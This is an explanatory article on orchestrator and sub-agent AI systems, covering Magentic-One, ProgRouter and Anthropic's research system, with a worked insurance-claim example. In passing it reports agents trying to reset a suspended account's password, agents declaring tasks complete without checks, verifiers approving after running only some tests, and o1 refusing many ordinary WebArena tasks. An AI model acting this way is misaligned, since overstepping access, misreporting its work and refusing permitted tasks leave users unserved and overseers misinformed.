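# Orchestrators and specialised AI sub-agents: how the systems are built and how their interoperability and transparency are tested

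## What an orchestrator does and what has to be checked

An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents, follows their progress and combines the results. These other agents, called sub-agents, each have their own instructions, tools and working text. Developers build such systems for jobs that are long or need several kinds of skill, such as changing a large codebase or gathering facts from many sources. Testing them is harder than testing a single chatbot because several programs, sometimes from different makers, must exchange data and act in a workable order, and outsiders may later need to find out what they did.

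Each agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large collection of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model can only produce text, so developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are other programs such as a search engine, a database or a file editor. The model writes a request for a tool in an agreed format. Ordinary software then runs the tool, adds the result to the model's text and calls the model again. *Building effective agents*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The loop stops when the model signals that the task is finished or when it reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

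A major reason to use several agents is the limited size of the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. A long job fills the window with search results, half-relevant files and dead ends. A sub-agent has its own window, so it can go through this material and return only a short finding. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes Claude Code, a programming tool, as working this way. The main agent edits files and runs commands itself, while sub-agents search a large codebase or look into side questions in the background.

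An orchestrator splits a task into subtasks and works out which of them need another's output. It then delegates each subtask by handing it to a sub-agent along with the goal, data, tools and limits. Choosing which sub-agent, model or tool gets a subtask is called routing. While the sub-agents work, the orchestrator monitors whether answers arrive and are usable. If an answer is missing or unusable, it can reassign the subtask or change the plan. Combining the outputs is called aggregation, which may be as simple as putting paragraphs one after another or may require deciding which of two contradictory reports to believe. The extra computation that a multi-agent system uses compared with a single agent on the same task is called coordination overhead.

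### Fixed paths and chosen paths

A system can contain several model calls and still have no orchestrator in this sense. A programmer can fix the sequence in ordinary code that calls the model once to read a document, again to check the contents, and a third time to write a reply. Anthropic calls this a workflow and keeps the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. Workflows are more predictable, but agents work better when nobody can predict how many steps a job will take.

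The boundary is less clear than the two terms suggest. The same guide classifies its "orchestrator-workers" design as a workflow, even though a central model decides the subtasks for each input. A reasonable reading is that code still fixes the overall structure, in which one model divides the work, others do it, and the first combines the results, while the model chooses only what happens within that structure. A tester can read a fixed workflow's path from the code before anything runs, but can see the path an orchestrator chooses only after the run, and the next run on the same input may take a different one.

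### The main arrangements

In a pipeline, each agent works on the output of the one before it. For example, one agent drafts advertising copy and the next translates it. The developer can put a simple programmed check between two steps to stop a bad result from reaching the next agent. Pipelines suit tasks that divide cleanly into fixed parts.

An orchestrator with sub-agents suits tasks that divide clearly into largely independent parts, and Anthropic recommends it as the starting point for most uses. Its weakness is that all information passes through the orchestrator. In an automated review of new code, for example, a security sub-agent may find a flaw in the login system that matters to the sub-agent examining the overall design. The orchestrator has to detect the connection and pass the finding on, and details tend to get lost after several handoffs.

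Peer agents have no permanent leader, and any of them may hand work to any other. One way to connect them is a message bus. Agents publish events under topics, and a router delivers each event to the agents that subscribe to its topic. New agents can join without changes to the existing ones. However, one security alert can set off a cascade through five agents that is hard to reconstruct, and if the router drops an event, nothing crashes, so the loss goes unnoticed.

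With shared state, the agents coordinate through a common store, such as a database or a document, that they all read and write. There is no coordinator whose failure would halt the rest. But two agents may investigate the same lead, or keep answering each other's notes indefinitely, so the designer needs an explicit stopping rule.

Real systems mix these. Any of them can also include a verifier, an agent that checks another agent's output and sends it back for repair. Anthropic warns that a verifier that is asked only whether the output is good, with no specific criteria, will approve whatever it gets.

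### Contract Net, KQML and FIPA

The problem of dividing work among programs is much older than language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of processors, called nodes, none of which has enough information to solve the whole problem. Nodes with tasks use a three-message negotiation to find idle nodes that could do them.

His example is a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. To get sensor data, node 25 broadcasts a task announcement. The announcement contains a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet (it must have a sensor and lie in area A), the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. Node 42 meets the conditions and sends a bid with its position and a list of its three sensors. Node 25 compares the bids and sends node 42 an award, which names the two sensors it should use. Node 25 is now the manager, which monitors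 the task and processes the result, and node 42 is the contractor.

A manager in the Contract Net does much of what an orchestrator does, with two differences. First, managers and contractors choose each other. The sensor nodes rank the announcements they hear and bid to the nearest manager, whereas a sub-agent in most present systems accepts whatever task it is assigned. Second, the roles are temporary. A contractor may divide its task and announce the pieces, which makes it a manager in turn, so a hierarchy forms for each job without anyone appointing a permanent head.

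Smith also distinguished between two kinds of protocol, a distinction that still matters for testing. Ordinary network protocols move bits reliably between machines, regardless of what the bits mean. A "high-level" protocol has to supply the meaning, which requires the nodes to share a language. His protocol specified what kind of information belongs in each part of a message but left the user to define the vocabulary, a task he called difficult.

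Researchers spent much of the 1990s developing common languages for software agents. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a US government-funded programme early in the decade. A KQML message specifies the act it performs, such as asking or telling, separately from its content. It also identifies the content's language and vocabulary so that the receiver can interpret it. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, built its own agent language on the same plan and turned the Contract Net into a standard sequence of messages. FIPA defined its acts partly by what the sender believes and intends. Critics objected that outside testers cannot inspect a program's beliefs, so they could not verify whether an agent obeyed the standard. Today, the Agent2Agent protocol provides a common way for language-model agents from different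 makers to communicate.

### An insurance claim and five questions

In an invented example, a pipe bursts in an insurance customer's kitchen on 3 April 2026. The customer sends the insurer a form, photographs and a plumber's quote for €4,000 before tax. Repairs are taxed at 20%. The policy began on 15 March and covers sudden leaks up to €10,000, but the customer pays the first €500 of any loss (the deductible). The insurer's orchestrator has four sub-agents.

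| Sub-agent | What it uses | What it should return |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | The form, the photographs and the quote | Burst pipe, 3 April 2026, €4,000 before tax |
| Policy checker | The reader's output and the policy | Covered, with a deductible of €500 |
| Damage estimator | The reader's output | A loss of €4,800 including tax |
| Letter writer | The outputs of the checker and the estimator | An offer of €4,300 |

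Anyone who wants to rely on this system has to check five things: whether the result is right, whether the messages are valid and the agents interpret them the same way, whether the steps run in the right order, whether anyone can explain the decisions, and whether all of this still holds when the data changes. The system can easily pass some of these checks and fail others.

A tester can check the result by comparing the letter's offer, which should be €4,300, with what a competent claims handler would pay. But this test can miss errors that cancel out. If the estimator omits a €500 item and the letter writer doesn't subtract the €500 deductible, the letter still offers €4,300, and the system passes despite both faults.

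Published scores often stop at this point. Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator MAI-DxO starts with a brief patient summary and decides what to ask and which tests to order before it makes a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports results published in the journal *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference works, and 80% of more typical emergency cases, compared with 47%. The physicians worked alone, so the comparison leaves out the specialist teams a hospital could call on.

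Such a score also doesn't show how much the orchestration contributed. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives some idea by comparing OpenAI's o3 model with and without the orchestrator. Alone, o3 diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, at an estimated medical cost of $7,850 per case. With the orchestrator, it diagnosed 79.9% correctly at $2,397 per case, or 85.5% at $7,184 in a higher-spending setting. The same design could therefore either cut costs substantially or raise accuracy by about seven points. The orchestrator's panel of five "doctors", one of whom argues against the favoured diagnosis, is a single model playing five parts, so the word "sub-agent" fits them less well than it fits the insurer's four.

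Communication between agents can fail even when every program runs without error. Interoperability, the ability of separately built agents to work together, has three levels. Syntactic interoperability means that the receiver can parse the message, for example by finding a date in the date field. Semantic interoperability means that both agents interpret the content the same way. If the document reader writes "03/04/2026" for 3 April and the policy checker follows the American convention, the checker reads it as 4 March, eleven days before the policy began, and refuses a valid claim. Behavioural interoperability means that the agents can complete joint work. For example, the checker might reply by asking whether the water came from the pipe or the roof, when the orchestrator has no procedure for questions from a sub-agent. The orchestrator then waits until time runs out, and the customer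 gets no letter even though every message was well formed and correctly interpreted.

An implementation conforms to a protocol if it follows the protocol's written rules. Conformance is worth testing, but conformance tests would not have caught the date problem unless the rules prescribed a date format.

To show the order of the subtasks, an engineer would draw the claim as a plan graph, with a point for each subtask and an arrow wherever one subtask needs another's output. Here, arrows run from the reader to the checker and the estimator, and from each of those to the letter writer. The four subtasks could run in 24 different sequences, but only two follow every arrow, because the reader must go first and the letter writer last. The checker and the estimator can run in either order or at the same time. If the letter writer starts before the estimator has finished, it has no amount to put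 in the letter, and a language model in that position may well make up a plausible one. Making the estimator wait for the checker is a milder mistake because it only wastes time.

Transparency is the degree to which an outsider can find out what a system did and why, whereas an explanation is a reason somebody states for a decision. Transparency depends mainly on the trace, the time-ordered record of the messages, model calls and tool calls in one run. A system can produce either a complete trace or a persuasive explanation without the other. Anthropic advises developers to pursue transparency by showing the agent's planning steps, but this provides only partial transparency because an agent can depart from its plan.

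An explanation is faithful if the stated reason influenced the decision. After the mix-up over the date, a letter saying "the damage occurred before your policy began" would be false but faithful, because the system refused the claim for that reason. A letter saying "we do not cover gradual leaks" might sound more sensible to the customer, but it would be unfaithful. Whoever has to repair the system could trace the error to the date field from the first letter but not from the second. Finding the agent and the step that caused a failed run is called failure attribution. Even in this small case the cause is debatable, because the reader agent wrote an ambiguous date and the checker agent misread it.

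Suppose that in September the plumbers' trade association adopts a new quote form, on which prices already include tax. The same repair is now quoted at €4,800. The document reader copies the figure accurately, the estimator adds 20% as before and gets €5,760, and the letter offers €5,260, which is €960 too much. The error occurs even though nobody has changed the software. Engineers use the term drift for changes like the new quote form, whether they occur in the data, tools or models that a tested system depends on. The usual defence is the regression test, which is repeated after a change to find out whether anything that worked has stopped working. It would help the insurer if a supplier replaced the model behind the estimator, but it would miss the error caused by the new quote form, because the stored test claims all use the old form and would still pass.

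## Magentic-One: an orchestrator that keeps a written plan and progress record

Magentic-One is an orchestrated system for jobs whose steps aren't known in advance, unlike the insurer's four subtasks, whose order is fixed before a claim arrives. It can be asked, for example, to find out which supermarkets near a Chicago park sell a ready-to-eat salad for under $15. Microsoft published the system with its code in November 2024, and *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes it in enough detail to follow a run step by step. The orchestrator writes its plan in a task ledger and its view of the team's progress in a progress ledger.

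### The two loops

When a request arrives, the orchestrator starts the outer loop by filling in the task ledger. It lists the facts it has, the facts it needs to look up, the facts it can work out by calculation or reasoning, and its educated guesses. The guesses cover things the model may have learned in training but can't verify. Agents can use them when stuck, without treating them as established. The orchestrator then reads a short description of each agent and writes a plan in ordinary language that assigns an agent to each step. The plan is a hint, so the agents don't have to follow it exactly.

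The inner loop carries out the work. In every round the orchestrator answers five questions, and the answers make up the progress ledger:

- Has the team fully met the request?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it moving forward?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction or question should that agent get?

The orchestrator adds one to a counter whenever it finds that the team is repeating itself or has stopped making progress. Up to a count of two, it continues with the next instruction, which leaves room for small errors. At three, it returns to the outer loop, writes down what may have gone wrong and what it has learned, and revises the ledger and the plan. Every agent then clears its working text and starts again. The run ends when the orchestrator judges the task complete or reaches a limit on time or attempts. It then reviews the whole transcript and gives an answer, or its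 best guess.

The orchestrator directs four sub-agents. WebSurfer operates a web browser, taking one action per request and reporting back with a screenshot and a description. FileSurfer reads local files but can't change them. Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal runs them without using a language model. Fourney and colleagues give the example of a puzzle that starts from a picture of Python code. FileSurfer extracts the code, Coder analyses it and ComputerTerminal runs it, which produces a web address. WebSurfer opens the address and finds a second program, which Coder and ComputerTerminal handle in turn.

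Because the work is divided by tool, the orchestrator only has to choose among four agents, and the chosen agent decides which clicks, searches or commands to use. The team is the same for every task, though, and Fourney and colleagues concede that unneeded agents can distract the orchestrator.

### A run that stalls and recovers

Suppose the insurer rebuilds its system on this design, and a customer leaves one digit out of the policy number on the claim form. The task ledger lists the €4,000 quote as a known fact, the policy terms as something to look up, the loss including tax as something to calculate, and "burst pipes are probably covered" as a guess. The progress ledger then develops as follows, with the answer to whether the team has met the request remaining "no" throughout.

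| Latest result | Repeating? | Advancing? | Counter | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader returns the date, price and policy number | No | Yes | 0 | Checker: find the policy |
| Checker finds no such policy | No | No | 1 | Checker: search again |
| Checker finds no such policy | Yes | No | 2 | Checker: search expired policies |
| Checker finds no such policy | Yes | No | 3 | Stop and make a new plan |

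Back in the outer loop, the orchestrator finds that the number on the form has nine digits, while the insurer's policy numbers have ten. It adds this to the facts and plans a search by the customer's address. The checker finds the policy, the estimator and the letter writer complete their steps, and the customer gets the offer of €4,300. The agents have cleared their working text, so the reader has to extract the date and price again unless they are in the task ledger.

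*AgentX* (2025) describes a run in which Magentic-One recovered from a failure. The plan was to download a research paper, extract the relevant sections and save a summary, but the extracting agent passed control back through the orchestrator and requested a second download. Before the orchestrator could write a new plan, it needed two extra model calls, one to update the facts and one to explain the failure.

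Recovery attempts can also fail. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of finding the decisive error in failed runs, including some by Magentic-One. In one run it describes, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the attempts to get back on course also failed.

### Scores and the test without ledgers

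Fourney and colleagues tested the system between August and October 2024 on three benchmarks, using models that are now several generations old. GAIA consists of questions that require several steps and tools, AssistantBench of time-consuming searches of real websites, and WebArena of tasks on copies of shopping sites, forums and similar services.

| Benchmark | Magentic-One | Best rival | GPT-4 alone | People |
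|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 38.0% | 40.5% | 6.7% | 92.0% |
| AssistantBench (with partial credit) | 27.7% | 26.4% | 16.5% | not reported |
| WebArena | 32.8% | 57.1% | 14.9% | 78.2% |

The gap to the leader on GAIA was well within the margin of error. The first two scores come from a version that used OpenAI's o1-preview for planning and coding and GPT-4o elsewhere. Using GPT-4o throughout the same design lowered the GAIA score by almost six points, to 32.3%. The WebArena score comes from the GPT-4o version because o1 refused many of the tasks, including 26% of those on a site for managing code. The system scored 35.1% on the WebArena tasks its developers had used for debugging and 30.5% on those they had held back, which they interpreted as mild over-fitting.

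To measure the orchestrator's contribution, Fourney and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one and reran GAIA's validation questions. Performance fell by 31%. This must be a relative drop, because the full system solves only about a third of the questions and removing FileSurfer alone lowered performance by 39%, which would be impossible in percentage points. They take the 31% drop as evidence that the ledgers matter. But the replacement only chose which agent would speak next, so it lacked a plan, a check for loops and instructions for the other agents as well as the ledgers. Any of these differences could explain much of the loss. A cleaner test would keep the planning and instructions and remove only the written record, but they report no such test.

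### Reading the ledgers

The ledgers help explain a run afterwards. They show what the orchestrator took as fact and what it marked as a guess, when it changed its plan, which agent it chose in each round, and what it asked that agent to do. In the insurer's case, they show that three searches failed before the length of the policy number was checked.

These records are less useful as evidence that the work went well, because the model that directs the team also judges the team's progress. Fourney and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the problems in the logs. The most common was agents repeating unproductive actions, such as the same failed web search, even though one of the ledger's five questions is about such repetition. The second most common was the system marking tasks as complete without proper checks, so a "yes" to the ledger's first question records little more than the orchestrator's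 opinion.

The ledgers also omit details such as WebSurfer's individual clicks. The full log includes these clicks, but the ledgers show only the instruction that led to them. Testing whether the reasons in the ledgers are faithful requires separate experiments.

The five questions also don't cover whether an action is permitted. During development, the agents failed to log in to a test website so many times that the account was suspended, and they then tried to reset its password. Trying to reset the password can look like a sensible change of approach in a ledger that tracks only progress.

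### From research system to Microsoft product

Magentic-One remains a research system, and Microsoft's *Magentic-One* page labels it experimental. AutoGen, the software it is built on, now gets bug fixes and security patches but no new features, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. AutoGen's successor is Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, which includes the Magentic-One design under the name "Magentic orchestration". Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced in July that Magentic orchestration was stable in both versions of the toolkit, Python and .NET.

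Developers now supply their own specialised agents and limit how many rounds the team may run, how many consecutive stalls trigger a new plan, and how many times the team may start over. Microsoft's example sets these limits at ten, three and two. The orchestrator, which the software calls the manager, still uses the prompts from the 2024 paper by default. The software sends a notice whenever the manager makes or replaces a plan or updates the progress ledger, so another program can store the whole sequence or display it as it happens.

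A person can also approve or revise the plan before work starts. This review is on by default in .NET and off in Python, so two teams building the same system may differ in whether anyone sees the plan in advance. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which Microsoft based on Magentic-One, also asks the user to approve changes the orchestrator makes to its plan partway through. Microsoft cautions that nobody has tested how well Magentic orchestration performs outside the original design. The 2024 scores are therefore weak evidence of how well an insurer's four agents would perform.

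Other developers have kept the ledgers but relied less on the model's own assessments. *GeoFaham* (2026), a system that analyses maps and satellite images after disasters, makes a new plan when work stalls because of problems that ordinary software can detect, such as repeated tool errors, empty outputs or missing files. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes a tax system whose subtasks have a fixed order, so ordinary code keeps both ledgers, hands out the work and retries failures, and the orchestrator makes no model calls. This version would suit the insurer's claims better than the original because their steps also have a fixed order, and the code would never start the letter writer before the estimator had finished.

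### ProgRouter: choosing a model for each step

Another weakness of Magentic-One was that most tasks took dozens of model calls, which could cost several dollars and take tens of minutes per task. One remedy is to use a small, cheap model wherever it is good enough. *PROGROUTER* (Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang, 2026) keeps a coordinator that maintains ledgers and selects the next role to act, such as analyst or coder. A separate router then selects the language model for that role at that step.

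The router first calculates a progress score from 0 to 1, g = b + αr + βd + γe. Simple rules class the work as invalid, recoverable, partly successful or complete, and this class determines the base value b and the weights α, β and γ. The other terms measure the share of requirements met (r), the trend over the last few steps (d) and how meaningful the latest change was (e).

Next, the router predicts how much each available model would raise the score. It combines one estimate based on numerical features of the job with another based on the coordinator's written summary. It keeps learning by sometimes choosing a model at random and measuring the actual change in the score.

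The router values the predicted gain, y, at V × (1 − g) × y, where V sets how much quality matters relative to time and energy. It then subtracts penalties for time and energy, which grow as the task uses up its budget. A further penalty builds up when earlier tasks have exceeded the average energy limit.

For the insurer's damage estimator, suppose that V is 100, a small model would raise the score by 0.05 and a large one by 0.10, and the large model's penalties are 2 points higher. Early in the claim, at g = 0.2, the gains are worth 4 and 8 points, so the router picks the large model. At g = 0.9, they are worth 0.5 and 1, so it picks the small one. This saves energy, but it assumes that progress matters less near the end. A wrong amount in the last line of an insurance letter makes the letter useless, even if the earlier steps went well.

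Li and colleagues tested the system on two sets of programming tasks (HumanEval Plus and MBPP), one of mathematics problems (MATH-500) and one of questions whose answers must cite sources (ASQA). They gave each set its own limit on average energy per task, in joules (J). The scores are pass rates, except on ASQA, where they measure how well the citations support the answer.

| Benchmark and limit | ProgRouter | Best rival router within the limit | Best single model |
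|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Plus, 4,800 J | 93.0%, 4,796 J | 90.9%, 4,483 J | 97.1%, 5,443 J |
| MBPP, 4,500 J | 79.4%, 3,376 J | 78.5%, 3,857 J | 93.9%, 4,804 J |
| MATH-500, 7,000 J | 84.3%, 6,112 J | 87.8%, 6,875 J | 92.2%, 26,276 J |
| ASQA, 19,000 J | 92.1%, 18,373 J | 89.8%, 16,368 J | 92.3%, 21,887 J |

ProgRouter beat the rival routers within the energy limit on three of the four benchmarks. The margins are small. HumanEval Plus has 164 tasks, so a lead of 2.1 points is three or four tasks at most. The comparison with a single large model depends heavily on where the limit is set. On MBPP, using Qwen 3.5 35B for every step exceeded the limit by only 7% and solved 14.5 percentage points more of the tasks. With a limit of 4,900 J, that policy would have won easily. The case for routing is much stronger on MATH-500, where the best single model used more than four times as much energy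 for a gain of eight points.

On its own, the smallest programming model solved 19.1% of HumanEval Plus and used 5,952 J per task, more energy than the best large model, because its failures led to repeated attempts. Within ProgRouter, it handled 84.3% of the calls, with occasional calls to larger models, and the system solved 93.0% of the tasks. But when Li and colleagues had the router simply pick the model with the most predicted progress per unit of cost, it favoured low-cost models that got stuck, and the pass rate fell to 17.7%.

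These experiments changed the router and left the coordinator in place, so they don't settle how much the ledgers contribute. Li and colleagues also have not yet tested ProgRouter on open-ended web navigation, which made up much of Magentic-One's work.

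## Anthropic's research system: delegation, its cost, and the return to fewer sub-agents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrator that runs inside the Claude chatbot and mainly does open-ended web research. This orchestrator, called the lead agent, creates as many sub-agents as a question seems to need and runs them in parallel, whereas Magentic-One uses one agent at a time from a fixed team of four.

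The lead agent plans its approach and saves the plan outside its context window, because the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens, which could include the plan. It then starts sub-agents, usually three to five at once. Each one searches in its own context window, assesses the results after every search, and returns a summary. The lead agent combines the findings and either starts more sub-agents or ends the research. A separate citation agent then goes through the report and the collected documents to find a source for each claim.

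The citation agent adds citations to a finished report, so they show readers where they can check a claim but don't establish where the lead agent got it. An accurate citation can still be unfaithful, meaning that the cited page played no part in what the lead agent wrote.

### What a sub-agent needs to know

At first the lead agent wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. No message was malformed and no program crashed, but the team did some of the work twice and left other parts undone. Anthropic concluded that a sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. An invented message for the first of those sub-agents could look like this:

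| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find out why carmakers ran short of chips in 2021 and when supply recovered |
| Output format | A dated list of at most ten events, with a source for each |
| Tools and sources | Web search, with company reports preferred to news articles |
| Limits | Leave out supply chains in 2025, which another sub-agent is covering |

Only the lead agent can write the last row, because only it has information about what the others are doing. According to jc-aiwiki's *Anthropic cookbook research agent prompts*, the prompt Anthropic later published for its lead agent requires further details, including background, key questions and suggested starting points.

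The lead agent also had trouble judging how much effort a question needed. Early versions started 50 sub-agents for simple queries and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic therefore wrote rules of thumb into the prompt. Under these rules, a simple fact needs one agent and three to ten tool calls. A direct comparison may need two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each, or 20 to 60 calls in total. Complex research may need more than ten sub-agents.

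Poor tool descriptions caused similar trouble. Anthropic had an agent try a badly described tool dozens of times and rewrite the description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

### The 90.2% gain and the token bill

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. Anthropic doesn't report either score. If 90.2% is a relative gain, as the wording suggests, and the scale ends at 100%, the single agent scored no more than about 53%. The single agent and the team could have scored 50% and 95%, or 10% and 19%.

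One question was to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing the companies among its sub-agents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. The task is close to ideal for a team because each company's board can be looked up independently.

The team also used far more computation. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many. This suggests that a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, although the two averages may cover different kinds of job.

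Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic says the result supports its design, because separate context windows let a system use more tokens than one window can hold. But if token use is the main factor, a single agent allowed to use more tokens might close much of the gap, and Anthropic reports no such test. The 80% also comes from a different benchmark than the 90.2%, so we can't use it to work out how much of that gain came from tokens and how much from teamwork. Researchers from Google and MIT have since compared single agents and teams under more controlled conditions.

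Spending isn't everything even in Anthropic's own data. Replacing Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

### Grading when many paths are valid

A tester can compare a run of the insurer's system with its plan graph, but a research question has no such graph. One run may consult three sources and another ten, and both may reach a good answer. Anthropic therefore judges the result and checks only whether the process was reasonable.

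It gives the grading to a language model with five criteria:

- Do the claims match the sources?
- Do the cited sources support the claims attached to them?
- Does the report cover everything the user asked for?
- Did the agents prefer original sources to weaker secondary ones?
- Did they use suitable tools a sensible number of times?

Anthropic tried several judges for the different parts, but a single call that returned a score from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail grade was more consistent and closer to human judgement. It worked best on questions with a definite answer, such as which three drug companies have the largest research budgets. Anthropic does not report how often the judge and the human graders agreed.

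The developers started with about 20 test queries. They argue that this is enough early on, when a change to the prompt may raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, or from 6 queries to 16. Twenty queries are far too few to detect the smaller improvements that come later. A five-point improvement means only one more successful query, while chance alone typically moves the result by about 11 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%.

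People also found faults that the automated tests had missed. They noticed that early agents regularly passed over academic papers and personal blogs with better information in favour of pages written to rank highly in search engines. Anthropic added advice on source quality to the prompts, which helped.

### Cognition's objection

In the same month, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, published the essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Yan, compares passing work between agents to the game of telephone, in which a whispered message changes as it passes from player to player.

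A summary titled *Cognition / Devin* sets out the two principles behind Yan's argument. The first is that agents should share their full traces, because a message that describes only the subtask omits the decisions made before it. The second is that every action involves unstated decisions, so agents working separately will make some that conflict. Biweekly Engineering's *The Case Against Multi-Agents* retells Yan's example of a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. If one sub-agent builds the background and another the bird, each has to decide details of style and movement that the instructions left open, and the parts may not fit together.

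The same thing can happen in the insurer's system. Suppose €600 of the plumber's €4,000 quote is for replacing an old tap unrelated to the leak. The policy checker excludes the tap in its reasoning but reports only that the burst pipe is covered. The damage estimator, working at the same time, assumes it should price the whole quote and returns €4,800 including tax. The letter writer combines the two results and offers €4,300. The covered loss is only €3,400 plus 20% tax, or €4,080, so the offer should be €3,580. The insurer overpays by €720, even though each sub-agent did its subtask defensibly.

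Yan proposes a single agent that works through the job in sequence, with all its earlier decisions in context. This would prevent the mistake, because the agent would have excluded the tap before estimating the price. But the insurer would no longer save time by running the checker and the estimator in parallel, and on a long job the single context window fills up.

LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* answers that reading is easier to divide than writing. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, accepts Cognition's point that "actions carry implicit decisions" and that this applies to both reading and writing, but argues that conflicts between writers do much more damage. Anthropic's system fits this rule, since the sub-agents search and the lead agent writes the report. The system's published prompt forbids handing the final report to a sub-agent.

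The distinction holds up reasonably well. When two searchers return contradictory findings, the lead agent can compare them and order another search. When two programmers make incompatible changes, the conflict ends up in the code, where it may go unnoticed until something breaks. But in the tap case, agents that only read still caused a wrong payment, because the decision to exclude the tap never appeared in a report. An orchestrator can only reconcile what its sub-agents tell it. In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments on what happens when their reports are false or incomplete.

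Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than the title of Yan's essay suggests. Anthropic wrote in its article that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context, and that most programming has fewer independent parts than research does. Cognition (2026) moved partway towards multi-agent systems in April 2026, when it announced that the field had changed and that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes these as arrangements in which one agent does the writing and others contribute judgement. For example, a separate agent reviews the code, or a small, fast model consults a larger one on difficult points.

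### Dividing work by what an agent needs to know

Anthropic later adopted much of Yan's reasoning in its advice. Its *Building multi-agent systems* estimates that a team of agents typically uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. The 2025 figures imply a factor of nearly four, which is within that range. The team uses the extra tokens to give several agents the same background, pass messages between them, and summarise results for each handoff.

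Anthropic also reports that teams often take longer overall than a single agent because they do so much more computation. Someone deciding whether to build a team needs this comparison. In 2025 Anthropic had reported that running agents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90%, but that reduction was relative to sequential work inside its own research system, not to a single agent.

Anthropic recommends grouping together work that needs the same background, so the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests. Market research on Asia and on Europe can go to different agents because neither task requires the other's material. Developers tend instead to divide work by type, with separate agents for planning, coding, testing and review. In an experiment with a team like this, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

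The insurer's four sub-agents fail this test because they are divided by type of work and all need the facts of the same claim. A better use of sub-agents would be to give each one a whole claim when hundreds arrive after a storm.

Checking is an exception because a verifier can test a result without knowing how another agent produced it, so little context is lost in the handoff. The most serious risk is that the verifier runs one or two tests, sees them pass and approves the result without running the rest. Anthropic therefore tells developers to instruct it explicitly to run every test.

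### Cheaper workers

In 2025 Anthropic presented sub-agents as a way to get better answers by using more tokens. A year later, as Arize's *How cheap models changed multi-agent economics* points out, it was presenting the same design as a way to save money, with a strong model planning and a cheaper one doing the reading. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 directing Sonnet 5 workers reached 96% of Fable 5's performance on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost.

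Claude Fast's *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration* gives the numbers behind these percentages. The mixed team answered 86.8% of the problems correctly at $18.53 per problem, while the more expensive option answered 90.8% correctly at $40.56. Over 100 problems, the more expensive option costs $2,203 more and gets four more answers right, or about $550 for each extra correct answer.

The Decoder says the mixed team was compared with Fable 5 alone, while Arize says the baseline was a team made up entirely of Fable 5 agents. If Arize is right, the result shows that cheap workers can replace expensive ones, but not whether a team beats a single agent.

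The saving also depends on how much there is to read. Problems in the full benchmark took about 31 million tokens of reading each. Lance Martin of Anthropic tried the same pairing on an easier subset that took about 0.37 million, Claude Fast reports, and found that the team cost 60% more than Fable 5 alone and did no better. The reason is that every handoff has a cost of its own. Suppose the orchestrator writes a brief of 2,000 tokens and the worker returns a report of the same length. At Anthropic's standard prices from September 2026, the exchange costs the following:

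| Step | Price per million tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 writes the brief | $50 | $0.100 |
| Sonnet 5 reads the brief | $3 | $0.006 |
| Sonnet 5 writes the report | $15 | $0.030 |
| Fable 5 reads the report | $10 | $0.020 |
| Total | | $0.156 |

Reading a million tokens costs $7 less with Sonnet 5 than with Fable 5. Leaving aside discounts for stored text, the handoff starts to save money once the worker reads about 22,000 tokens. If the insurer's policy document has 12,000 tokens, handing it to a cheap checker saves about 8 cents on reading but costs almost 16 cents. If a worker reads 500,000 tokens of web pages, the saving is $3.50, and the cost of the handoff hardly matters.

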